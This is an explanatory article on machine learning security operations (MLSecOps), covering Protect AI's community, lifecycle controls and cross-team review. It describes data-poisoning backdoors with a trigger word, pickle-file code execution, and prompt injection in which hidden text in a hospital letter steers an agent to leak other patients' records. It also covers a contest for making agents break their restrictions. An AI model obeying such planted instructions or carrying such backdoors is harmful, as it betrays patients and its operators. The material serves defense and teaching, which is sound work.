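# Charlie McCarthy and the MLSecOps community's case for machine learning security operations

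## What MLSecOps is and who promotes it

MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, is the practice of building security into every stage of making and running a machine learning system. It covers the training data, the model, and the code around them. The name is modeled on DevSecOps, an established practice in ordinary software. Protect AI, a security company in Seattle, did much to promote MLSecOps and opened an online MLSecOps Community in 2023. Charlie McCarthy led that community, hosted its podcast, and in 2025 wrote a series of articles on the subject with Diana Kelley, the company's chief information security officer.

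### From DevSecOps to MLSecOps

In many companies, one group used to write software and another ran it. DevOps (development and operations) joined the two. Programmers submit small changes, automated systems test each one, and whatever passes goes out to users quickly. Security practices did not keep up. According to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), teams still treated security as a last checkpoint before release, so flaws from the early stages survived until deployment, when they cost more to fix.

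DevSecOps moves security checks earlier in software development. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as adding security to the DevOps model from the outset. When a programmer submits a change, one scan checks the new code for known kinds of mistakes and another checks the outside libraries it relies on. A failed scan can block the change. Practitioners call this earlier checking "shifting left" because diagrams of the process usually run from design on the left to release on the right.

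MLOps, or machine learning operations, adapts DevOps to machine learning. A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote, but a machine learning model gets its behavior from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until they fit a large set of examples. A team therefore has to record which version of the data produced which model. It also has to keep checking the model after release, because real-world conditions change from those in the training data, which practitioners call drift. *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (2020), an article from the IT services company NTT DATA, reports that many models were less accurate than expected in the first months of the Covid pandemic because the incoming data had drifted. Teams usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data, and MLOps automates much of that work.

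MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps did to DevOps. Kelley and McCarthy define it in the first article of their series, Protect AI's *The Evolution of AI Security* (2025), as a concept that "extends DevSecOps principles to machine learning workflows". OpenSSF defines it in nearly the same way, as security integrated within MLOps. Both definitions rely on the analogy with DevSecOps, but MLSecOps has to protect data, model files, training pipelines and machine learning tools as well as code.

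Data comes first because an attacker who can slip examples into a training set can change what the model learns without altering the code. Kelley and McCarthy imagine a company whose content moderation model trains on data with subtle planted patterns and later lets harmful posts through. A code scanner would not detect this attack because the code has no flaw.

Teams save trained models as files, which people share and download much as programmers share libraries. *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), an article from Robust Intelligence, another AI security company, warned that most popular models were still stored in insecure formats such as pickle. Loading a pickle file can execute instructions that someone else put in it. Kelley, in an article for the trade publication SC World, compares such a file to a Trojan horse.

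Safer file formats solve only part of this. A file can load harmlessly and still contain a model that somebody trained to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Robust Intelligence noted that inspecting the model's weights, the numbers it learned, will not easily reveal the fault, and that an engineer cannot remove it the way a programmer corrects a few bad lines of code. A security patch for a model may therefore look a lot like a new model, as Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) wrote in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*.

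The training pipeline is the chain of automated steps that gathers data, trains the model, tests it and releases it. Because the pipeline runs repeatedly, an attacker gets more than one chance. NTT DATA was already worried in 2020 that poisoned inputs from a live service could pass unchecked into the next round of training. The tools, meaning the frameworks and servers on which all of this runs, have bugs like any other software. When Protect AI (2024) announced a training course, Kelley cited an attack on Ray, a widely used open-source AI framework, and said it had affected thousands of companies and servers.

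MLSecOps is the work of defending machine learning systems against attack, though the name can sound like machine learning for SecOps. SecOps, or security operations, usually means watching an organization's systems for intruders, and the people who do it use machine learning too. A list of questions for Google's cloud security podcast, posted on Google Cloud Community, includes "This has nothing to do with SecOps, right?" That is more or less right. For example, a phishing filter that uses machine learning to spot fraudulent web pages is machine learning applied to security. Robust Intelligence described attackers who altered their phishing pages until filters of this kind missed them, and defending the filter against those attackers is MLSecOps.

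### Where the term came from

Protect AI did not coin the term "MLSecOps". Eugene Neelou claims to have coined it in 2017. He made the claim in *Introducing MLSecOps* (Neelou, 2022), a set of conference slides, while he was chief technology officer of Adversa AI, a startup that tests AI systems by attacking them. Robust Intelligence also credited him in an article on 15 February 2023, six weeks before Protect AI launched its community. That is weak corroboration, because the article's author had organized a hacking competition with Neelou and calls him a colleague.

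A firmer date is 22 May 2020, when an NTT DATA article set out to "introduce" MLSecOps and offered a simple framework of checks for data preparation, training and live use. The following year, Kalin and colleagues introduced the term again, by explicit analogy with DevSecOps. They borrow a scheme from cybersecurity in which a yellow team builds a system, a red team attacks it and a blue team defends it. Mixed teams pass the attackers' knowledge to the builders. An orange team, for instance, teaches model builders how attacks work before they choose a dataset or a design. The paper introduces MLSecOps in one sentence, as the name for building in such protections from the strategy phase onward.

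Neelou's subtitle was "DevSecOps for Software 2.0". Several people may well have coined the term MLSecOps independently, since anyone who knew DevSecOps and MLOps could have combined the two names. When Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, explained the idea on Snyk's podcast episode *The Five Pillars of MLSecOps with Ian Swanson*, the host, Guy Podjarny, still called it "a new term".

Not everyone uses the name MLSecOps. *SecMLOps* (2026), an academic paper, describes the same idea under the name in its title. Other organizations have adopted Protect AI's spelling. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has announced an MLSecOps research series, and OpenSSF built its MLSecOps guide on a reference architecture from the telecoms company Ericsson. The practice therefore has supporters outside Protect AI, though the community and its teaching materials were Protect AI's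 own.

### McCarthy and the community

Protect AI (2023) announced the MLSecOps Community on 30 March 2023 as an online community with a weekly podcast, learning resources, events and a Slack group. The community describes its audience as machine learning practitioners, data scientists, security professionals and policy makers. Most of these people would not otherwise read the same material.

McCarthy's role is documented mainly through Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast*. The notes to one episode credit "Charlie McCarthy, MLSecOps Community Leader" with the introduction. The episode list names McCarthy as community manager at the start of the third season, in an interview about tricking generative AI with crafted prompts. The interview was with Sander Schulhoff, co-founder of the education company Learn Prompting. Kelley and other Protect AI staff also hosted episodes, and Martin Stanley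 of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined once as a guest host. By the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security trade event, Madi Vorbrich was the community manager.

Diana Kelley and Charlie McCarthy made the written case in five articles on Protect AI's blog, two published on 26 March 2025 and the others on 3, 16 and 22 April. The series applies CISA's Secure by Design principle to AI systems. The principle is that makers should take responsibility for security from the first design decision. The articles open with the general argument and move on to defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the whole system. The third article covers AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software), the fourth covers tools, and the last works through a healthcare case. Because the byline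 is joint, outsiders cannot tell which sentences are McCarthy's. Kelley's article for SC World and Swanson's interviews make much the same argument, but they are the words of McCarthy's colleagues.

*AI/ML Security in Retrospect*, The MLSecOps Podcast's two-part review of its first season, shows most clearly how the podcast divides up the field. McCarthy introduces the first part, which replays clips from eight earlier episodes on adversarial machine learning (fooling a model into wrong answers), supply chain vulnerabilities, and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would). The second part covers governance, risk and compliance; model provenance (the record of where a model came from and how it has changed); and "Trusted AI", the community's heading for bias, fairness and explainability. Apart from red teaming, these topics are the five categories from the 2023 launch.

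The episode notes recommend the review as a starting point for newcomers, who can pick a clip that interests them and follow the transcript's links to the full conversation. This is sensible advice, because the back catalogue covers subjects as different as Swiss law, bug hunting and corporate procurement, and someone who started at the top of the list would have trouble seeing how the episodes are related.

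### Protect AI's commercial interest

Protect AI sold products for the problems that its community described. The first article in the series recommends that organizations keep an AI bill of materials, an inventory of an AI system's components, including datasets, pretrained models, frameworks and code. The company's Radar platform produced such inventories. The article also recommends red teaming, and the podcast's episode notes link to Recon, Protect AI's automated red teaming product, and Guardian, its security product for models. The company also offered free, open source tools, including LLM Guard, a toolkit for securing exchanges with language models.

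None of this makes the advice wrong. NTT DATA recommended attack testing and filtering of training data in 2020, before the community existed, and OpenSSF's guide builds on open-source tools. But a vendor gains when customers believe a threat is large and their existing tools miss it. Protect AI's claims of this kind, such as Kelley's figure for the Ray attack, are more credible when someone without a product to sell has found the same thing.

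Palo Alto Networks (2025), a much larger cybersecurity firm, announced on 28 April 2025, six days after the last article in the series, that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. It completed the purchase on 22 July and said that Protect AI's technology and staff would become a central part of its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. Swanson joined as a vice president for that product.

### The resources and their state in late 2026

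*The MLSecOps Podcast* is now best treated as an archive. Apple's directory lists 58 episodes and gives the active years as 2023 to 2025. The latest known episode, *Season 3 Finale*, compiles lessons from more than 20 practitioners and researchers. The archive is still useful to learners, though it doesn't cover anything attackers or defenders have learned since it was recorded. Most episodes run between 20 and 50 minutes, many let a specialist explain an attack or a defense at length, and the transcripts link to further reading.

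The quickest introduction to MLSecOps is MLSecOps Foundations, a free video course that Protect AI announced on 5 September 2024. Kelley leads the course, which has four parts and 20 modules averaging three minutes each, or about an hour in total. It covers securing models, assessing risks, auditing suppliers, responding to incidents and putting a team together, and it ends with a certificate. An hour is enough to learn the vocabulary and the main topics but hardly enough to learn how to carry out an audit, so the certificate is weak evidence of that skill for an employer. Registration on the course page, Protect AI's *Get MLSecOps Certified*, was still open in September 2025, after the sale. It is uncertain whether the course is still open to new learners in late 2026, or whether people can still join the Slack group and the events, where members could put questions to people doing the work.

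Huntr is the resource with the clearest signs of continued activity. It began as a bug bounty platform, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws, and the podcast promoted it as the first one for AI and machine learning. Participants looked for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and wrote up the steps to reproduce them. Huntr, now under Palo Alto Networks, stopped accepting new reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining reports a month later. It said it wanted to spare the volunteers who maintain those projects from sorting through reports. Its separate program for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

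A competition replaces the old bounty. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* set the launch for 12 June 2026. Each challenge puts an AI agent, such as a stock brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot, in a sealed-off test environment with tools and restrictions, and entrants write prompts to make it do something forbidden. Software checks whether each attack worked, and the top entrants win cash. This is quicker to start than bug hunting and probably more fun, but it teaches a narrower skill. Entrants learn to get an agent to break its restrictions, but not how to find a flaw in a training framework or explain it to the people who must fix it.

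Between 18 November and 9 December 2025, Palo Alto Networks republished at least three of the Kelley and McCarthy articles on its own site, crediting them to Hitendar Sethi and Kay Clark. The reissued article on agents, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), opens with the same text as Protect AI's *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) of 3 April, except that the "five-part series" has become a "four-part series", which omits the healthcare case. A white paper from the same project, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI's Front Lines*, was still on the company's site in September 2026 with the definition of MLSecOps unchanged. Readers who find the later versions first may credit the argument to Sethi and Clark, but the version by Kelley and McCarthy is about eight months older.

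## Security at each stage of the machine learning lifecycle

In a Forbes article, Swanson calls the MLSecOps Community's five categories the domains of MLSecOps. They are model provenance, trusted AI, adversarial machine learning, supply chain vulnerability, and governance, risk and compliance. Supply chain vulnerability concerns the data, code and models an organization gets from others. Governance, risk and compliance deals with laws and internal rules, such as those on where personal data may be stored.

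A team also needs to know what to do and when, so the second article in the Kelley and McCarthy series, reissued as Palo Alto Networks' *Building Secure AI by Design* (2025), arranges the work in five stages: scope, data preparation, model training, testing, and deployment with monitoring. For example, a hospital might want a language model to summarize referral letters for its doctors. It downloads a model from a public repository, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own letters, and then puts it to work.

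### Scope

The danger at the design stage is a vulnerability that no later check will fix. Kelley and McCarthy's control is threat modeling, in which a team works out who might attack the system, what they could reach and how. This produces a list of security requirements, though it misses anything the team doesn't think of. The hospital's team should notice, for example, that outsiders write referral letters and so control some of the text the model reads. The team might then require that the model only draft summaries and never change a patient's record.

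The hospital also starts an entry in its AI bill of materials (AI-BOM). According to Kelley's LinuxInsider article, *How To Secure AI With MLSecOps*, this inventory should also record license risks and where the training data came from. The entry could reveal a license that forbids the hospital's use, or a component with a published flaw. When someone announces a new flaw, staff can look up which servers have it.

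Kelley's list also includes "known or unknown vulnerabilities", but no inventory can list a flaw that nobody has found. The entry is also limited to what the publisher knows. If the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, the AI-BOM will list the dataset but not the poisoning.

### Data preparation

Data poisoning works because training teaches a model to reproduce patterns in its examples. Suppose an attacker adds examples in which a rare phrase, called a trigger, always comes before a particular kind of output. The model learns that pairing along with everything else, which gives it a hidden behavior called a backdoor. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the rest of the model's behavior barely changes.

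In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published strong evidence that an attacker can poison a language model without controlling a certain percentage of its training data. Researchers had assumed that attackers needed such a percentage, which for a large model means an impractical number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model normally got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

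The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual data, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

It then gave the models 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of their output, which is high when text is close to random. A rise of more than 50 meant visible gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

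In a second experiment, closer to the hospital's situation, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

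The backdoor in the 72 models only produced gibberish, and the team did not test whether it would survive the further training that models usually get before release. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior, and that an attacker's main difficulty has been getting chosen documents into a training set. The study shows that attackers who manage this need surprisingly little material, but it did not measure how often they succeed.

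For this stage, Kelley and McCarthy recommend vetting data sources and validating the data and its labels to produce a cleaned dataset whose origins the team can trace. For a pedestrian detector, the academic paper *SecMLOps* proposes keeping a set of verified clean examples, equal to at least 10% of the training data, and quarantining new data that differs too much from it. This could catch crude tampering, but 250 documents in a huge collection will hardly change an average. The hospital can check its own letters, but it can't inspect the data behind the downloaded model unless the publisher has released it.

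### Model training

Before fine-tuning, an engineer has to load the downloaded file. Saving a model turns it into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the model from those bytes, a process called deserialization. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, some of which can call functions by name. An attacker can add a call that runs a system command. The command runs with the engineer's permissions as soon as the file loads, before the model processes any input, and it could copy patient records or leave the attacker a way back into the system.

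Programmers have dealt with deserialization flaws in ordinary software for many years, and pickle is a general Python format, so Palo Alto Networks is wrong to describe this threat as "unique to AI" in the white paper behind the reissued series. The new part is that people routinely download large files of this kind from strangers.

A static file scanner reads the file without loading it and looks for suspicious calls. In the hospital's case, its report would probably expose the planted command unless the attacker had disguised it well. A file format that stores only numbers prevents attackers from planting commands in the file.

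Scanning a model's weights for a backdoor is much harder. The fourth article in the series, reissued as Palo Alto Networks' *Tools and Technologies for Secure by Design AI Systems* (2025), lists backdoors among the things static scanners look for there. It gives no detection rates, so a hospital should ask for test results. Souly and colleagues still list backdoor detection as a subject for future work.

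Kelley and McCarthy place model signing at the deployment stage, but the hospital needs to check the publisher's signature now. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. The hospital recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone swapped or altered the file on the way, the check fails.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these bytes, so a signed model can still contain a backdoor. In the poisoning experiments, the backdoor entered during training, before there was a finished file to sign. A publisher who had unknowingly trained on those 250 documents would sign the result in good faith, and the signature would be valid. A malicious publisher could sign a bad model too. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches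 the hospital's version, which the hospital has to sign itself.

### Testing

Prompt injection is the main attack to test for here. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A referral letter might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to leave out the patient's allergies. The doctor would not see it, but the model would process it with the rest of the letter and might follow it.

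In older injection attacks, a program similarly treats a visitor's input as code and runs it. Programmers can usually prevent this by passing the input separately from the code, but language models don't separate instructions from input as firmly. Their answers also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time.

Kelley and McCarthy propose red teaming as the control. The hospital's testers would write letters with hidden instructions, run each one many times, and report how often it worked. This should catch at least the versions of the allergy attack that the testers think of.

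Testing would probably not catch a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled their trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who came close to the trigger would probably not notice. The series is right that AI-driven testing tools can cover far more inputs than people can. This helps with prompt injection, but not much with backdoors. A trigger of ten random letters would have about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tool that tried a thousand a second would need over 4,000 years to get through them.

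### Deployment and monitoring

Once the system is live, attackers can send it real letters, try to replace the model, or trigger a backdoor already in it. Kelley and McCarthy recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs and raising an alarm when its behavior changes. Investigators can use the log after an incident, but it also contains the text of patients' letters, so the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the records system.

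Monitoring would catch a backdoor like the one in the 72 models the first time it was used, because the output would be obvious gibberish. It might also catch the planted command from the pickle file, if the server began to contact an unfamiliar address. But a summary that leaves out one allergy looks exactly like a good summary, so a person or a second program would have to compare it with the letter to notice the omission.

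The series also suggests tools that automatically restore a safer version of a model when something goes wrong. For the hospital, this works if the fault was introduced by last month's fine-tuning, but not if the original download contained a backdoor, because every earlier version would have it too.

### How the stages match outside frameworks

Kelley and McCarthy match each stage to three outside frameworks. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, also lists the top ten risks for language models. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions called Map, Measure, Manage and Govern.

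| Stage | NIST function | OWASP risks | Examples from ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Map, with policy under Govern | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain | Supply chain compromise |
| Data preparation | Measure | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Model training | Manage | Improper output handling, excessive agency, vector and embedding weaknesses | Access to the model |
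| Testing | Measure | System prompt leakage, unbounded consumption | Prompt injection, model evasion |
| Deployment and monitoring | Govern | Misinformation | Jailbreaks, model tampering |

Each of OWASP's ten risks appears at exactly one stage, which seems too neat. Prompt injection, for example, is listed under scope, when there is no system to attack yet, but not under deployment, when real attackers appear. The mapping is useful as a reminder of when to start thinking about each risk, but a team that used it as a checklist for each stage would look for prompt injection too early and not check for it again.

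The NIST column has a similar problem. In NIST's framework, Govern runs through the other three functions because someone has to set policy and hold people responsible throughout. The series attaches Govern to deployment and, for policy questions, to scope. This leaves the stages in between without it, and those are where the hospital most needs someone with the authority to reject a doubtful dataset or refuse to load an unsigned file.

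### Is ordinary software security insufficient?

Swanson wrote that DevSecOps "isn't enough", and the white paper calls traditional tools insufficient because AI systems are unpredictable. Poisoning supports the claim that these tools are insufficient, but unpredictability isn't really the reason. A code scanner would just as surely miss a backdoor planted by poisoning in a model that always gave the same answer to the same input.

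In August 2026, however, attackers exploited a familiar kind of weakness in MLflow, an open-source platform that teams use to manage machine learning models from training to release. MLflow can send a message to a web address when its list of models changes. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, anyone who could reach the server could make it send a test message without logging in. The server checked the address it was given, but it followed redirects without checking the new address. An attacker could redirect it to an internal service of the cloud provider that hands out credentials, and the server would return the service's reply to the attacker.

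This is server-side request forgery, a common type of web flaw that is not specific to machine learning. The record lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the security firm WatchTowr saw attacks within hours of the flaw getting its official number. MLflow already had a flaw of the same type in the same feature, which GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-2393* (2026) dates to May, but attackers needed an account to exploit it. The ordinary remedies would have helped: requiring a login, keeping the server off the public internet, and installing version 3.15.0, which fixed the flaw.

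A second case involves MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. Amazon's security researchers found that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to attack it in September, The Hacker News reports in *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The server required no login by default. It also did not check where uploaded files would be saved, another old web flaw known as path traversal. The agents were writing files to a university's server within about 11 minutes.

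In a later session they planted a file that Python runs at startup, then used the server's training feature to start Python, which gave them full control of the machine. The maintainers had merged a fix into the public source code by 19 October, but they did not release a fixed version until 22 November, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). The next day CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, as Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes. In January, MITRE (2026) recorded a path traversal flaw in MONAI, the related imaging toolkit, in a function that downloads private model bundles. Other download functions in the same code already had the proper check.

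The claim is right if it means that ordinary security leaves some attacks uncovered, but ordinary security matters no less for machine learning. In both of these real intrusion campaigns, the attackers got in through a common web flaw, while the poisoning results come from a laboratory. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the victim of a well-made backdoor has little reason to report anything. Still, a hospital whose labeling server has no login should add one before looking for a backdoor detector.

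### What the defenses cost

Defenses inside the model also have drawbacks, which *SecMLOps* measured in a system that detects pedestrians in street photographs. The researchers trained on 2,975 images from German cities and combined four defenses: mixing patches of different images to dilute poisoned ones, stopping training early, training on deliberately altered images, and transferring what a larger model had learned to a smaller one.

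They then attacked the system. In the poisoning attack, each pedestrian label had a 10% chance of being moved to an object such as a tree. Two other attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, make small changes to a photograph that push the model toward a wrong answer. The table gives the average share of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the system missed.

| Attack | Missed without defenses | Missed with defenses |
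|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defended system also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15% more processor time. Training took longer, and stronger settings were not always better. In a separate comparison without attacks, the miss rate was 23.65% with the strongest setting and 11.3% with no defense. Using only early stopping and training on altered images sometimes worked as well as the full combination of defenses, or better.

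These results support using defenses during training, but they don't test MLSecOps as a whole, because the experiments did not measure whether inventories, signatures or governance prevented anything. The researchers also warn that their settings could be wrong for other fields, so the hospital can't use this table to estimate its own costs.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The defended system's miss rate for pedestrians is 1.5 percentage points higher on normal images and 20.7 points lower under FGSM. If every miss counted the same, the defenses would be worthwhile only once attackers had altered about 7% of the images, which is a lot for a car on an ordinary road. But attackers choose when to attack, and would presumably do so when a missed pedestrian would be hit.

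## Why security and machine learning teams are asked to work together

Deciding whether a defense is worthwhile requires knowledge that many companies split between two departments. A machine learning team can measure how much the defense reduces accuracy, and a security team has a better idea of who might attack and how. Kelley and McCarthy argue in their article on AI agents that the two teams have to work together once a model can act through other software.

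McCarthy and the MLSecOps community argue that the machine learning team understands the model, while the security team understands the software around it. Some attacks require both a weakness in the model and a permission in the software. If the teams review their parts separately, both can therefore approve a system that is unsafe as a whole.

In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent send out private data through legitimate-looking API calls, which are requests from one program to another.

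### One attack and two reviews

Suppose the hospital turns its letter summarizer into an agent that can look up patients' records and email the clinic that sent the letter. An attacker sends a referral letter with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other patients and put their test results in its reply.

The machine learning team tests the model on letters like this without connecting it to the real records or the mail server. The team finds that the model follows the hidden text, say, one time in fifty. The worst result in this test is a bad summary, and the doctor still has the original letter, so the team might accept the risk.

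The security team checks the records system and the mail server. The connections are encrypted, and the agent has its own account with permission to read records and send mail. During the attack, the logs would show well-formed requests from an authorized program.

In a joint threat model, the teams would follow the letter's text from its arrival to every action it could cause. They would see that a stranger can write text that steers a program that can access everyone's records and send them out. The failure rate of one in fifty then looks much worse, because an attacker who sends 100 letters has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

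A cautious security engineer who knows very little about language models could also catch this without joint work, by treating every request from the agent as if an attacker had written it and restricting the account accordingly. Security engineers have long known about the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions, and the MLflow flaw worked that way. Kelley and McCarthy therefore overstate when they write that the attack exists in neither traditional software nor standalone models. The engineer would still have to know that the agent needs this treatment and which requests its job requires, but the machine learning team could probably explain both in one meeting.

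Some failures of this kind can happen without an attacker. Kelley and McCarthy imagine a bank where an AI system mislabels a customer's regular international payments as suspicious. Other systems act on the label without checking it, freezing the customer's accounts and blocking a $10 million transaction. A team that tested only one of those later systems might find nothing wrong with it.

### What the teams would do together

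Kelley and McCarthy suggest either one team with both security and machine learning expertise or two teams with clear handoffs and joint reviews. Joint reviews are cheaper and are probably enough for a hospital with one agent.

Besides sharing a threat model, the teams would test the whole system. According to the series' white paper, from Palo Alto Networks, agents can behave differently in a larger system, so testers have to cover the interactions between components. The hospital could connect its agent to a copy of the records system filled with fictional patients, and to a mail server that doesn't deliver messages. Testers would then check both what the agent wrote and what it tried to send.

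The two teams need the same connection for monitoring. The machine learning team's logs contain the letter and the model's output, while the security team's logs contain the requests. If every request includes the number of the letter that led to it, the hospital can raise an alarm when one letter causes the agent to open thirty patients' records. Without that number, thirty lookups could look like normal activity on a busy morning.

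Someone also has to take responsibility for the problem. The security team might want the model to resist hidden instructions better, while the machine learning team might want narrower permissions. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of AI compliance in industry, similarly found that some departments did not want responsibility for compliance and thought another department should take it. Some participants were certain that accountability lay with the AI provider. The interviews were not about joint security reviews, but people are probably not much keener to take responsibility for those.

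An executive with authority over both teams can settle such disputes. In the opening article on Protect AI's blog, Kelley and McCarthy call for board-level oversight and for AI security staff with real influence over product investment. The white paper adds a "Secure AI by Design council" with central and distributed parts, but the council would have little power to settle disputes if it couldn't delay a launch.

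### Five layers of protection for an agent

Kelley and McCarthy apply defense in depth to agents using five layers. The last column of the table shows what each layer could do about the hidden text in the hospital's letter.

| Layer | Main controls | Effect on the letter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Validate training data, control access to data sources | Little, unless access rules already hide other patients' records |
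| Model | Harden the model, block harmful outputs, check updates | Lowers the success rate, but not to zero |
| Agent logic | Check that actions fit the goal, limit the agent's capabilities | Could stop a lookup of unrelated patients |
| API and integration | Authenticate and authorize every request, check inputs and outputs | Refuses requests beyond the agent's permissions |
| Action execution | Monitor actions, require approval for risky ones, reverse mistakes | A person could stop the email |

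Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, is probably the most useful control because it works even if nobody recognizes the attack. If the agent's account can open only the record of the patient named in the letter, the agent can't fetch other patients' records even when the model follows the hidden text. An attacker could still name a particular patient to get that person's record, so the hospital should also let the agent send email only to addresses the hospital already knows. Kelley and McCarthy suggest permissions that depend on the task and expire, so the agent could lose access to the record once it finished the letter.

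The records system has to enforce these limits, because an instruction telling the agent to open only one record is just more text, which an attacker can try to override.

Human approval helps only if people see what the agent is about to do. If the approval screen shows the agent's own description of the email, the hidden text may have shaped that description, so the screen should show the actual recipient and attachment. The hidden text may also shape the explanations that Kelley and McCarthy recommend for human overseers. The screen should appear rarely, as the article implies by restricting approval to high-risk actions. A clerk who has approved 200 harmless emails that day is unlikely to read the next one closely, and the hospital can't reverse the mistake once the email is sent.

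Five layers also give less protection if they share a weakness. For example, the hospital might use a second language model to check whether the agent's actions fit its goal. If that model reads the same letter, the hidden text could fool both.

### Who else has to take part

The MLSecOps Podcast's *Securing AI* explains in practical terms why cooperation is difficult. The hosts were Daryan Dehghanpisheh of Protect AI and Martin Stanley of CISA, not McCarthy. The guests were Gary Givental of IBM and Kaleb Walton, who had moved from IBM to the credit scoring company FICO. Walton said that mature development teams have security controls throughout their tools, but that the researchers who build models had none: "They don't even know what you're talking about." Stanley added that the researchers' work can also get past security professionals, because they don't know what they are looking at.

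Data causes much of the friction. A programmer can usually write software with made-up data, but a researcher needs realistic data to build a useful model. Givental gave the example of data scientists in North America who need a European customer's data. Somebody has to decide whether they may see it, where it can be stored and how to keep it from leaving, so the people responsible for privacy and for the data itself have to be involved. If nobody has that job, Givental said, the question becomes "a hot potato". Givental proposed a secure sandbox, where data scientists can work with the data but not take it away, and perhaps a person with the authority to grant access. Walton wanted each group to experience the other's difficulties early and often.

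McCarthy's interview with Cari Miller of the AI Procurement Lab, in The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Governance Essentials*, extends the discussion to the people who buy AI systems. They discussed a risk management framework for AI purchases and a September 2024 memo from the White House budget office on how US agencies should acquire AI. Miller emphasized AI literacy and cooperation across departments.

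A hospital that buys its AI agent may never see the training data or the model's weights, so its best chance to ask for test results, an AI bill of materials and notice of model changes is before it signs the contract. But a purchasing officer won't know to ask for these unless someone from security or machine learning has explained why they matter. In a podcast episode from NASPO (2025), an association of US state procurement officials, Gisele Waters recommended a cross-functional AI procurement team as one of the first steps. The team would examine how the organization buys AI, since people are already buying it whether they know it or not.

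### Who does what in outside frameworks

In August 2025, OpenSSF published a guide that it describes as a collaboration between Dell and Ericsson. The guide assigns fictional employees to nine stages of the machine learning lifecycle. Pang, a product security engineer, takes part in all nine. Allison, a machine learning engineer, takes part in six, and Daniel, a data scientist, takes part only in experimentation and the development of the training pipeline.

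The assignments have a gap at continuous training, where the system automatically takes in new data and retrains the model. OpenSSF lists data poisoning as a threat at this stage but assigns only Pang and Allison to the stage. Dibby, the data engineer whose work includes incoming data, appears only at the earlier data stage. The guide also describes a data governance analyst and a security governance lead but assigns neither to a stage, and it leaves out executives because it focuses on technical roles. A hospital could use the guide to decide who should check a dataset, but would still have to decide who can stop a launch.

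Pang's job description covers software security: secure development, standards and automated code testing. It doesn't mention machine learning. OpenSSF recommends that security staff who help the machine learning team have suitable skills, so Pang presumably needs some training. Having one person work on nine stages could also create a bottleneck.

*SecMLOps* describes eight roles, including a new one, the SecMLOps engineer, who tests security, monitors the live system and responds to incidents. A business stakeholder sets strategy and oversees policy, and the other roles each need some security knowledge. The paper's table appears to swap two entries, since it lists attacks on models and how to train models that resist them under data engineers, and secure data ingestion under data scientists.

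### Is MLSecOps a separate discipline?

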